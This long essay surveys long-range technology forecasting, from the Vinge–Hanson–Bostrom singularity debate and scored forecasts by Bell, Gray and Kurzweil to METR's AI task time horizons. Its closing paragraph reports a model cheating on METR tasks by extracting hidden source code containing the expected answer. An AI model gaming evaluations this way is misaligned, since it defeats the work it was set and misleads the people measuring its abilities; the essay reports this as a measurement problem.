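One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, found at least three separate claims in the word "singularity": that technology will at some point advance extremely fast (verticality), that people will create minds superior to their own (superintelligence), and that beyond some point people can predict practically nothing (unpredictability). Bostrom asked whether Vinge would say, if the first two turned out to be true and the third false, that there had been no singularity or that there had been one whose nature he had misunderstood. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that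 people did not talk past each other.

He doubted Unpredictability even if the other two claims were true. He pointed out that it is a very strong claim, because it says that people now know little about the world after the singularity and that such knowledge "cannot be had". Anyone convinced of this would have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a desirable way, since nobody could tell which present actions would lead to which results. The claim could still be true, but a person cannot consistently accept it and also recommend precautions.

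Bostrom then listed some things he thought people could predict. Based on physics and the usefulness of resources, he expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he expected economic rationality to explain some of their behaviour. His most ambitious suggestion was that people might be able to predict the outcome just by working out the values of those who would build the superintelligence. The builders could choose its goals, and its technology would give it great power to make the world match them.

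He called this the track hypothesis. It holds that the future contains a limited number of tracks, each ending in the state that best satisfies some value, and that events on a track continue to its end. Bostrom rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would inevitably rebel and choose a worthier purpose. He thought that was at most a fact about human psychology. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

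### Which of the counterexamples survive

One part of the prediction about space is much better supported than the other. Well-tested physics implies that the sphere will not expand faster than light, whatever the machine wants. But there will be a sphere only if a lone superintelligence wants to expand, or if at least one of several does and the others fail to stop it. Bostrom used the prediction to dispute Vinge's suggestion that the sky looks empty because advanced civilisations have become too strange to interact with. In his reply to another commentator, Vinge said that intelligent species destroying themselves would explain the silence better than the singularity would, so the empty sky does little to settle the disagreement.

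The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the thirteen, gave better examples of physical limits. One is the 1982 proof that no device can copy unknown quantum states. The proof used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, and the limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to anyone else. Nielsen concluded that people could learn a great deal about the limits of future technologies without being able to describe them. His example also supports Popper, since physicists had all the premises for half a century without knowing the conclusion.

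Vinge had once suggested that, after the singularity, any goal that a human could state and objectively measure might be attainable. Nielsen's examples persuaded him that some clear goals were unattainable.

Economic theory may still let a forecaster predict which kinds of agents will prosper without understanding any of them, because competition can favour efficient agents whatever they are thinking. But this requires several agents, none of which can overpower the rest, and Bostrom himself suspected that there might be only one. In that case, economic theory would be little help in predicting what that agent did next.

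The argument from values matters most of the three, because it would let people predict how the world itself will be arranged, but it is also the least secure. It works only if the builders give the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could give it others. The commentators also disagreed about whether builders should try. Yudkowsky argued in the same exchange that imposing goals on an AI was a bad idea and that it should work out for itself what was good, a view he later abandoned. A forecaster would also have to know who the builders will be and what they will want, which may change with discoveries not yet made.

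Even if people knew a machine's values, they might not be able to predict the details of the future it would create. Bostrom asked what the universe would have to look like to contain the most pleasure possible, and admitted that the answer might be hard to compute and that people might never intuitively grasp what living in such a future would be like. Of his three counterexamples, only the physical limits hold without assumptions about the machine's goals or the number of machines. Those limits refute the claim that people can predict nothing, but they do not make possible the detailed forecasts that Vinge ruled out.

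### Hanson's objection and Vinge's answer

Hanson criticized the comparison behind the thesis, that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. The comparison assumes that all minds can be ranked on a single scale and that none can understand another ranked far above it. Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly. Humans have language and general concepts, and their sciences of mind already describe many kinds of mind that do not exist. Groups of people also understand and manage systems too complex for any one member. He thought our view of the future fades gradually into "a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a sharp horizon.

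*Incomprehensible Minds*, a July 1998 mailing-list post, proposes imagining many kinds of possible minds and working out when someone would want to build each kind and which kinds selection would favour. Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, compared the gap between people and superhuman minds to the gap between a small computer and a large one. Both computers can run the same programs, given enough time and memory, whereas a wristwatch cannot run them at all.

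A forecaster lacks the time and memory needed to follow a superior mind's reasoning. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, or about 36 billion in three minutes. A person could understand any one of them, but would need more than a thousand years to retrace the search behind a single move, even checking one position every second without sleeping. Hanson's argument gives good reason to think that people could understand a superior mind's actions if somebody explained them afterwards. But a prediction has to be finished before the event, so the same mind could be both comprehensible and unpredictable.

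Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He restated his claim in a milder form, that superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still found this version very credible, and he kept the stronger one as an intuition. But he had come to see more merit in a view close to Hanson's, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's but draw on a vastly better equivalent of intuition. People might then understand its decisions roughly as they understand those of a colleague with uncannily good hunches.

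This was a considerable retreat from "unknowable". In a post on 7 September 1998, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that the word was not meant literally, and turned to timing. He said most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of improving their technology. Vinge expected superhuman machines within a few decades, and a similar change within a few years after that. Hanson took Vinge to be arguing that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he thought history was evidence against this. Progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Over the past century, computers had become far faster without much increase in economic growth.

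Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the argument by email. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might still be too weak to affect overall growth, and that their influence might appear only past some threshold. That was a fair answer to Hanson's second point, but it gave no way to estimate the threshold. Vinge was less certain of a transition than his reputation suggests. Asked to bet, he ranked a very fast transition as the most likely outcome. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people would fail to manage the complexity of large software. Hanson eventually gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

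Finney also tried to improve the comparison with lower animals. He wrote that insects do not understand people, but they probably do not understand anything, so it is fairer to ask whether their behaviour works as well around people as it does in the rest of their surroundings. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and cockroaches thrive in human houses. By analogy, people might predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

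The analogy is less reassuring than it seems. Natural selection shaped insects' habits over many generations by killing those whose behaviour served them poorly, but people would meet their first superintelligence without that preparation. Insects' habits also fail them when the stakes are highest. For example, a butterfly's habits don't prepare it for a farmer's decision to plough up its meadow.

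### A limit that depends on who is looking

Mike Lorrey, another participant in the email discussion, thought that the singularity would never arrive for people who kept up with it. As technology improved their minds, they would see further, and the point at which the future became incomprehensible would stay ahead of them. Bostrom had already suggested in 1997 that "the horizon" was a better name for the idea that people cannot predict past a certain point. A horizon in the everyday sense moves with the traveller, and people in different places have different horizons.

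A black hole's horizon is a less suitable image. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, a set of draft answers about the singularity, points out that physics still applies there and can predict what happens to an object that crosses it.

Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would regard the event as a horizon, but he preferred "singularity" because he doubted that such a person would still be the same person. An embryo changes so much in becoming a child, he wrote, that "enhanced" seems the wrong word. If he was right, the moving horizon does little to help a forecaster who wants to know what will happen to people as they are now.

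Better tools could still help that forecaster predict further ahead before any such change, as AI systems have begun to do in forecasting tournaments. This help would be limited, because a forecaster can use only the machines that exist, not the more capable ones whose behaviour is in question. Each new generation of machines would move the limit forward, but its builders would still have to decide whether to switch it on before they could use it to make predictions.

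## How earlier forecasters handled the limit, and how their forecasts turned out

People have published forecasts for distant years despite arguments about the limit, and enough of those years have arrived to compare the forecasts with events. The computer engineers Gordon Bell and Jim Gray allowed for the uncertainty with a very wide range. Vinge described several possible futures instead of choosing one. Kurzweil extended the curve past the supposed wall and gave dates for what he expected beyond it.

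### Bell and Gray's range for 2047

In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Bell and Gray (1997) thought it safe to predict that the computers of 2047 would be at least 100,000 times as powerful as those of 1997. If processing, storage and networks all kept improving by 60% a year, the figure would be 10 billion.

The lower figure, a 100,000-fold improvement by 2047, starts from the chip industry's 1994 roadmap. The roadmap projected 450 times as many transistors on a chip in 2010 as in 1997, which is also growth of 60% a year. Computers would then need to improve by a further factor of only about 225 over the next 37 years, or 16% a year. The lower figure therefore assumes that the trend holds for thirteen years and then slows to one doubling every four or five years.

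The top of Bell and Gray's range is 100,000 times the bottom. In the earlier worked example, a fifty-year range extended by a factor of 250 in each direction, or about 60,000 from end to end, so their range is about as wide as the error formula implies. But the top of their range is the trend itself, so it allows for a large slowdown but not for faster growth.

They did not specify which computers they meant, or at what price, so checking the range involves some choices. The largest machines are the easiest to follow. In *The Folly of Prediction*, a talk about his own record, Bell (1999) noted that supercomputers had reached a trillion calculations a second and that the largest cost about $100 million. In 2022 the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which cost roughly $600 million, passed a million times that speed. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 170,000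 times in 25 years. Growth of 60% a year would have raised it about 130,000 times, and the low path less than 3,000 times.

By this measure, hardware was still on the upper path halfway through the period and had already passed the figure that Bell and Gray considered safe for 2047. Memory did much worse. The roadmap they relied on called for 8-gigabyte memory chips by 2010, but the largest on sale that year held about half a gigabyte.

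The supercomputer comparison also makes current progress look better than it is, because growth has slowed. If performance per dollar now improves by about 30% a year, as the figures of Pilz and colleagues imply, the 25 years after 2022 will multiply it by about 700. The total factor for 2047 would then be about 120 million, somewhat above the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The range is so wide that the forecast was likely to be right, but it did exclude a plateau soon after 2010, which would have left computers far below the low end.

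In a 1972 talk at MIT, Bell had predicted such a plateau, saying that semiconductors would improve for six more years and then level off. He later explained that a generation of chips took about three years to develop, and that as an engineer he could not see past the next two generations. He thought other engineers who worked on three-year product cycles tended to make the same mistake.

Such a limit stays the same number of years ahead of the people who believe in it, and it comes from how they plan their work. In 2015, the chip industry forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021, which was also six years ahead, although one match is weak evidence. Forecasts of human-level AI follow a similar pattern over a longer period, with many giving a date 15 to 25 years after they were written.

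### Vinge's scenarios

Vinge, who described the opaque wall, warned a conference of computing professionals against accepting "a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", or any single grand projection, in *Hardware Trends and Software Futures* (2005). He recommended working out several credible scenarios, with signs that would show which one was coming true. Three of his four scenarios depend on what happens to exponential growth in hardware.

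| Hardware growth | Scenario | What happens |
|--|--|--|
| Collapses | The Machines Stop | Semiconductor chips, which almost everything has come to depend on, fail together. |
| Levels off | Legacy Software Forever | Hardware designers run out of ideas, or programmers cannot manage any more complexity. |
| Continues | The Technological Singularity | Growth lasts long enough to produce minds that surpass humans. |
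| Continues for at least a few years | Ubiquitous Law Enforcement | Harmful advances in software let the authorities build enforcement into everything. |

Scenarios suit a forecaster who believes in a wall of prediction, because the forecaster only has to recognise the developments that lead to it. Vinge conceded that scenarios would not cover every surprise.

Two years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) asked what would follow if the wall never appeared. He still called a singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He said it would make long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, but without one, planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal. He sketched three histories spanning tens of thousands of years. In one, a new nuclear standoff ends in war. In another, population falls peacefully and everyone comes to live well.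 In the third, which he found much more plausible than the peaceful one, civilisation repeatedly collapses in disasters and recovers.

Distance in time alone did not stop Vinge from discussing the future. He could not predict what would happen after 2030, but he was willing to discuss the year 20,000 in these histories. The people in them are still human, so he thought he could say something about what they might do.

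Vinge's scenarios include collapse, a plateau and continued growth, so a correct forecast among them would mean little. His warning signs of a failed singularity are easier to check. He expected it to begin with software projects that collapsed ever more spectacularly as they tried to use more powerful hardware. Customers would then stop wanting better chips, manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's law would fail before reaching any physical limit. Nearly twenty years later, demand has grown instead, as the recent jump in technology companies' investment shows. This is evidence against his plateau scenario so far, although heavy investment can also come just before a bust.

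Vinge took more risk by forecasting a date. In 1993, he allowed thirty years for superhuman intelligence, and that period ended in 2023, but his range of 2005 to 2030 has about four years left as of October 2026. AI systems now match or beat people at a growing list of tasks, including some forecasting tournaments, but none has surpassed humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", the standard in his 2007 talk. If 2030 passes without such a machine, his date will have been wrong, but his claim about the wall will remain untested because he tied it to the machine's arrival.

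### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil made far more specific claims. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life at several dates from 2009 to 2099, then speculates about the thoughts of intelligent beings thousands of years from now. He expects a machine to pass as human by 2029 and has a $20,000 bet on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor.

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 have attracted the most scrutiny. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports his own grades for the 108 forecasts he counted.

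| Kurzweil's own verdict | Forecasts |
|--|--|
| Entirely correct by the end of 2009 | 89 |
| Essentially correct, meaning due within a few years | 13 |
| Partly correct | 3 |
| About ten years off | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 |

The top two rows together make up 94%, and the top row alone 82%. Kurzweil had not yet published his marking of each forecast, so the science journalist John Rennie, who wrote the article, examined Kurzweil's defence of some that a blogger had challenged. Kurzweil insisted that three-dimensional chips were in common use in 2009, but a 2008 market survey had forecast that they would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of other chips by 2015. He had forecast that glasses would project images into their wearers' eyes, and counted this as correct because some such devices existed. To defend his forecast that people would commonly use translation software on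 the telephone, he pointed to apps that had appeared at the end of 2009.

Rennie thought even some of the clear successes were less impressive than they looked. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with foreseeing in 1990 that ordinary people would use networked computers every day, but by 1987 French households and businesses were already using almost three million terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers.

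Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power are easier to score because they contain numbers. The book forecast that a $1,000 computer would do a trillion calculations a second in 2009. A desktop machine with a good graphics card reached that speed on time, although its main processor alone fell well short. In his 2001 essay, he forecast that by about 2023 a thousand dollars would buy 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain. In 2023 a leading graphics card cost $1,600 and did about 80 trillion calculations a second, or 50 trillion per thousand dollars, which is 1/400 of the forecast. With the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use, it was about 1/50.

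Computing would need 8 to 13 years to make up that difference at 60% a year, or 15 to 23 years at the recent 30%. The error arose because Kurzweil expected the growth rate to keep rising, but growth in performance per dollar has apparently slowed. He was right about the direction, so anyone who used his forecast in 2001 to plan for vastly cheaper computing would have done well, unless they needed the date to be accurate.

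His forecasts of how people would use computers are harder to measure, because some may have been early and others wrong, and a number of years or a factor of error can't express that difference. He was right that people would mainly use portable computers and that these would come in many sizes. He also wrote that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, some of them in rings and earrings. He expected software to do the teaching in schools while teachers looked after motivation and well-being. He also expected cars to drive themselves on intelligent highways. Driverless taxis began carrying paying passengers in several American cities, but more than ten years after his date and on ordinary streets.

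### Does accuracy drop at some distance?

Bell, Vinge and Kurzweil made too few comparable forecasts to show how accuracy changes with how far ahead they looked. Two larger studies, both from the same research firm, used the same rule to judge forecasts that named a year for an event. A forecast succeeded if it missed the actual date by no more than 30% of the time between when it was made and the year it named. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

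The earlier study (Fye and colleagues, 2013) covered only technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarises its results. The firm's later study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), analysed 423 forecasts from reports published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources.

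| Years ahead | Successful, Fye and colleagues | Successful, Mullins |
|--|--|--|
| 1 to 5 | 38–39% | not studied |
| 6 to 10 | 38–39% | 34% (16 of 47, all at 10 years) |
| 11 to 20 | 14% | 34% (42 of 124) |
| More than 20 | removed as outliers | 37% (94 of 252) |

Success rates in the figures from Fye and colleagues appear to drop sharply at about ten years. Mullins's later figures show no drop, and she found no statistically significant difference between forecasts that looked different distances ahead. The choice of documents might explain the disagreement, because the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study and selected reports partly for their analytical rigour. The ten-year group is also small enough that its true success rate could easily be 20% or nearly 50%. The mixture of subjects does not explain the disagreement, since the technology forecasts in Mullins's study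 succeeded 37% of the time.

This rule allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast can miss by three years and still succeed, while a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine. The constant success rate that Mullins found is therefore what one would expect if typical errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast. Accuracy would then decline gradually, much as Farmer and Lafond found in their hindcasts of technology costs. A true wall would make the success rate collapse beyond some forecast length, despite the wider margin.

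Mullins also found that forecasts extending numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, while those based on expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time. This is encouraging for extrapolation, but almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, so their low success rate may reflect that report rather than experts in general. The study estimated that random guessing would succeed 21% of the time, so every method did about as well as guessing or better. That estimate depends on an assumption about how far off a random guess might be.

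Gaps in the data may matter more than any of these comparisons. The researchers could verify only 57% of the forecasts they wanted to score. They then dropped 12 that had missed by more than 23 years, although including them would lower the overall success rate by only about one percentage point. They report that events were as likely to come early as late, but they counted only events that had already happened. The forecasts this leaves out are the most likely to have been too optimistic.

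Kott and Perconti reached a much more favorable conclusion in their own study. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020, published between 1991 and 2000 in sources that included a magazine article, a policy report and a novel. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scientists judging each forecast. The average score was 0.76, which would be remarkable for forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead if the standard were the same as in the other studies.

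Kott and Perconti scored the forecasts quite leniently. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, a working system had passed its tests anywhere in the developed world, was on sale, or was in even experimental use. It still counted if the technology arrived ten years early or was not widely adopted. They chose this rule because armies often do not field a new technology until they need it. They were stricter with hedged statements such as "possible if research succeeds", which they treated as firm predictions. But they excluded vague forecasts, and published the results two years before the target date.

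Political forecasts give a different reason to suspect a wall. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring the predictions of political and economic experts, has written that there is no evidence that such forecasters can predict anything ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". But when he published his main results in 2005, only a few ten-year forecasts had come due, and most of his "long-term" forecasts looked three to five years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) re-examined the figures and found that accuracy had fallen towards chance at that range, but by less than he had assumed. Tetlock and colleagues did not publish evidence about the longer forecasts until 2023.

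Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, had hoped to learn from past exercises how far to trust long-range forecasts, but concluded that they taught him little. Most forecasters did not say how confident they were, so a reader cannot tell whether being right half the time is a good result or a terrible one. Few studies compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending the previous trend, so accuracy on easy questions can be mistaken for skill. Some forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could mean access for thousands of people or for billions.

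In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel judge these, and about 45% passed. The later study by Mullins scored 32 forecasts from the same book under the 30% rule, and 12 (38%) succeeded. The two success rates are fairly close, but they come from different selections of forecasts and different definitions of success, so the agreement may be luck.

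Kahn and Wiener also gave a rare indication of their confidence, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers several readings of that sentence and thinks they most likely meant that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. If so, they were confident about far more than they knew. They could have learned this only by checking earlier forecasts of the same kind.

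All these studies score only the predictions forecasters made, not the developments they failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, since a country can suffer as much from a weapon nobody predicted as from a predicted one that never arrives. Communications of the ACM's *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future* describes an extreme case from 1892, when an American press association asked 74 prominent people to describe the world a century later. They foresaw railways and pneumatic tubes as the main forms of transport, and none of them mentioned broadcasting, genetic engineering or the computer. Popper's argument implies that forecasters will miss developments like these, so accuracy scores that leave out omissions are poor evidence against it.

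### Amounts of computing and its uses

The accuracy of forecasts varied with their subject at least as clearly as with their time horizon. In Albright's study, eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication passed, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. The judges gave high marks to "pervasive business use of computers" and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the lowest marks to human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining.

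Albright suggested that forecasters could rely on steady gains in computing power and falls in its cost because both were already visible in 1967. The military forecasts for 2020 show a similar gap. Those about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. With 38 forecasts in one group and 43 in the other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Kott and Perconti nevertheless say that the reasons for it are far from obvious.

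These results are for whole fields, which combine forecasts of amounts with forecasts of uses. One forecast of use, "Pervasive business use of computers", succeeded. But a broad forecast that people will use more of something cheap is much safer than a forecast of what they will do with it. This one specified no industry, product or date before 2000, and many large companies already owned a computer in 1967.

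The most direct comparison is with forecasts made before the computer age. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked predictions that Americans made in those years about new technologies and their effects. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves, and experts in a technology were no better at predicting its future than anyone else.

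Bell's own record fits this pattern. In 1975, when he ran research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment, he forecast that a shared computer system then priced at $1 million would cost $8,000 in 1997. Bell and Gray report that this was accurate, but Bell did not foresee that falling prices would create a market for 100million personal computers a year. Digital's president was further off in 1977, when he predicted that there would be no market for computers in the home.

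Bell and Gray say that Bell's hardware forecasts were usually too cautious and his software forecasts too optimistic. In 1960, after working on speech recognition for a year, he was certain that computers would recognise speech by 1980, and he decided to leave the field because the problem would take twenty years to solve. It took about forty, and he reckoned that he was typically too optimistic by a factor of two. A forecaster with both habits will underestimate future computing power and overestimate what software will do with it, so the date of any new application is uncertain for two reasons.

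Other well-known forecasts also correctly predicted how computers would be used but not when. In the 1960s, researchers at MIT predicted that people would buy computing as a utility by the 1980s. According to Communications of the ACM, today's cloud services fulfilled that prediction about thirty years late. In 1950, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected that by 2000 machines could often pass for human in a five-minute conversation, and he thought memory would be the main obstacle. Computers had enough memory by then, but machines that could converse that well did not appear until the 2020s. Such examples probably make forecasters look better than they were, because people forget the forecasts that never came true.

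The technology that makes a use possible is harder to foresee than the use itself. Bell and Gray point to the American engineer Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 described a library of linked documents much like the World Wide Web. Bush expected it to run on dry photography, which proved completely impractical. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer made of gears. Neither man could have predicted when such a machine would arrive by extrapolating the technology he had in mind. Kurzweil charted the right quantity, but he was still off by a decade or more.

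## How AI forecasters set their limits now

Kurzweil forecast how much computing a thousand dollars would buy and then guessed what people would do with it. AI forecasters still start from compute, but they now also try to measure what AI systems trained with it can do. A full forecast therefore has three steps: how fast compute will grow, how much more capable this will make AI systems, and how far the new capabilities will change work and society. An error in one step carries over to the next, and the data get poorer with each step.

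### Compute figures that companies keep private

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. The computing power of leading supercomputers has grown by a factor of only 2.5 each year, but companies can also train a model for longer or on several machines at once. Over two years, compute would rise 16-fold at the lower rate and 25-fold at the higher one, which is a small difference for forecasts in this field.

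The estimates depend on figures that the leading companies have largely stopped publishing. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, and outsiders have only rough estimates for most of the leading closed models of 2026. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) pieced together OpenAI's research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data on OpenAI's spending. To turn dollars into operations, they had to guess which chips the company had used, what it had paid for them and how much of the time the chips were in use.

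Without these figures it is hard to tell why AI is improving. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. But the published study was heavily redacted, so other forecasters can't repeat the calculation.

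The estimate also included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the commentator Zvi grants that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that progress had jumped once without a change in its underlying rate. A forecaster outside the companies may therefore be extrapolating from an incomplete set of models as well as from uncertain estimates of compute.

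### How METR fits its task time horizon

Most of the forecasts discussed here measure capability by METR's task time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, take a person a few seconds. The harder ones include making a financial program run thirty times faster, which takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and each AI model attempted each task about eight times.

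For every model, the researchers then fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and b determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%, which implies that b is a little below 1. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes and 12% of the time on tasks of 20 hours.

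These time horizons are averages over very different tasks. METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, and the line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. An exponential fitted these points far better than either a straight line on an ordinary scale or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

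The doubling time matters much more to a long forecast than the exact horizon of any one model. Kwa and colleagues start from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, and ask when a model will reach one working month, or 167 hours. That takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were half as long, it would take one more doubling, or about seven months. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

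The paper also says that as long as the horizon shows no sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". The researchers considered more flexible curves but decided that twelve leading models were too few to fit them, so they discuss possible changes of trend in words instead. Training models to take long sequences of actions might keep speeding up growth, or might have been a one-time gain. Limits on compute would probably slow growth, and AI systems that do AI research would probably speed it up.

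The horizon could also become infinite on a finite date without unlimited intelligence. A system that could do at least half of everything human experts can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite 50% horizon by definition, and the curve would go vertical on the date the system appeared. The system might still be no better than the experts, so the infinity would mean that the measure had stopped being useful, much as the infinity in von Foerster's formula meant that the formula had failed.

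### Two fits that differ more than twentyfold

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the measurements in January with 228 tasks. It reports several doubling times, which depend on how far back the data go. The table applies three of them to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and has a measured horizon of 320 minutes.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years | Wait for a one-month horizon |
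|--|--|--|--|--|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | 70 hours | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 260 hours | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300 times | 1,600 hours | 1.2 years |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 23 after only two years, whereas in the earlier worked example on the price of computing, the 95% range took twenty years to reach a factor of 14 either way. Both rows are defensible. The long record contains more models and is less sensitive to any one of them, but it is misleading if progress sped up in 2024. The short record would reflect such a change, but it relies on few models over a short period.

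The choice of data matters more here than the published margins of error. METR's fit to the data since 2023 has a 95% range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time. Over two years, those limits give 113-fold and 23-fold growth, which differ by a factor of about five.

The growth estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older set, the data since 2024 gave a doubling time of 109 days, or growth of about 100 times in two years instead of 300. The new set lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers this an acceptable tradeoff for a better test.

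The disagreement looks much smaller when measured in years. A one-month horizon arrives in early 2027 on the fast fit and in mid-2028 on the slow one. That is accurate enough for deciding whether to prepare for such systems this decade, but of little use for judging what a model will be able to do on a particular day in 2027.

A forecaster can also use both rates. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post about the January update, uses the faster rate for current growth but forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

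*METR time horizons* explains that companies had been raising their spending from a low base on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of all compute, the compute it uses can no longer grow much faster than the total.

Even if the doubling time were measured well, it would be unclear what a doubling means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 fell within that easier range. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no scale for AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer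 does, so a claim that capability itself grows exponentially has no clear meaning. Chess ratings raised the same problem. Forecasters can still predict METR's number, but the problem weakens any inference from that number to how much more able the systems will be.

### A limit of measurement

METR distrusts values above 16 hours on the January task set because of how it fits the curve. Finding the length at which a model succeeds half the time requires many tasks both shorter and longer than that, and the set had too few tasks that the best models fail. It had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had been timed on five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimated.

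Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how imprecise horizon estimates become near the top of the scale. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% range ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The previous leader had scored about half as much two months earlier, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the task set nearly saturated.

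Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored the runs in which it cheated.

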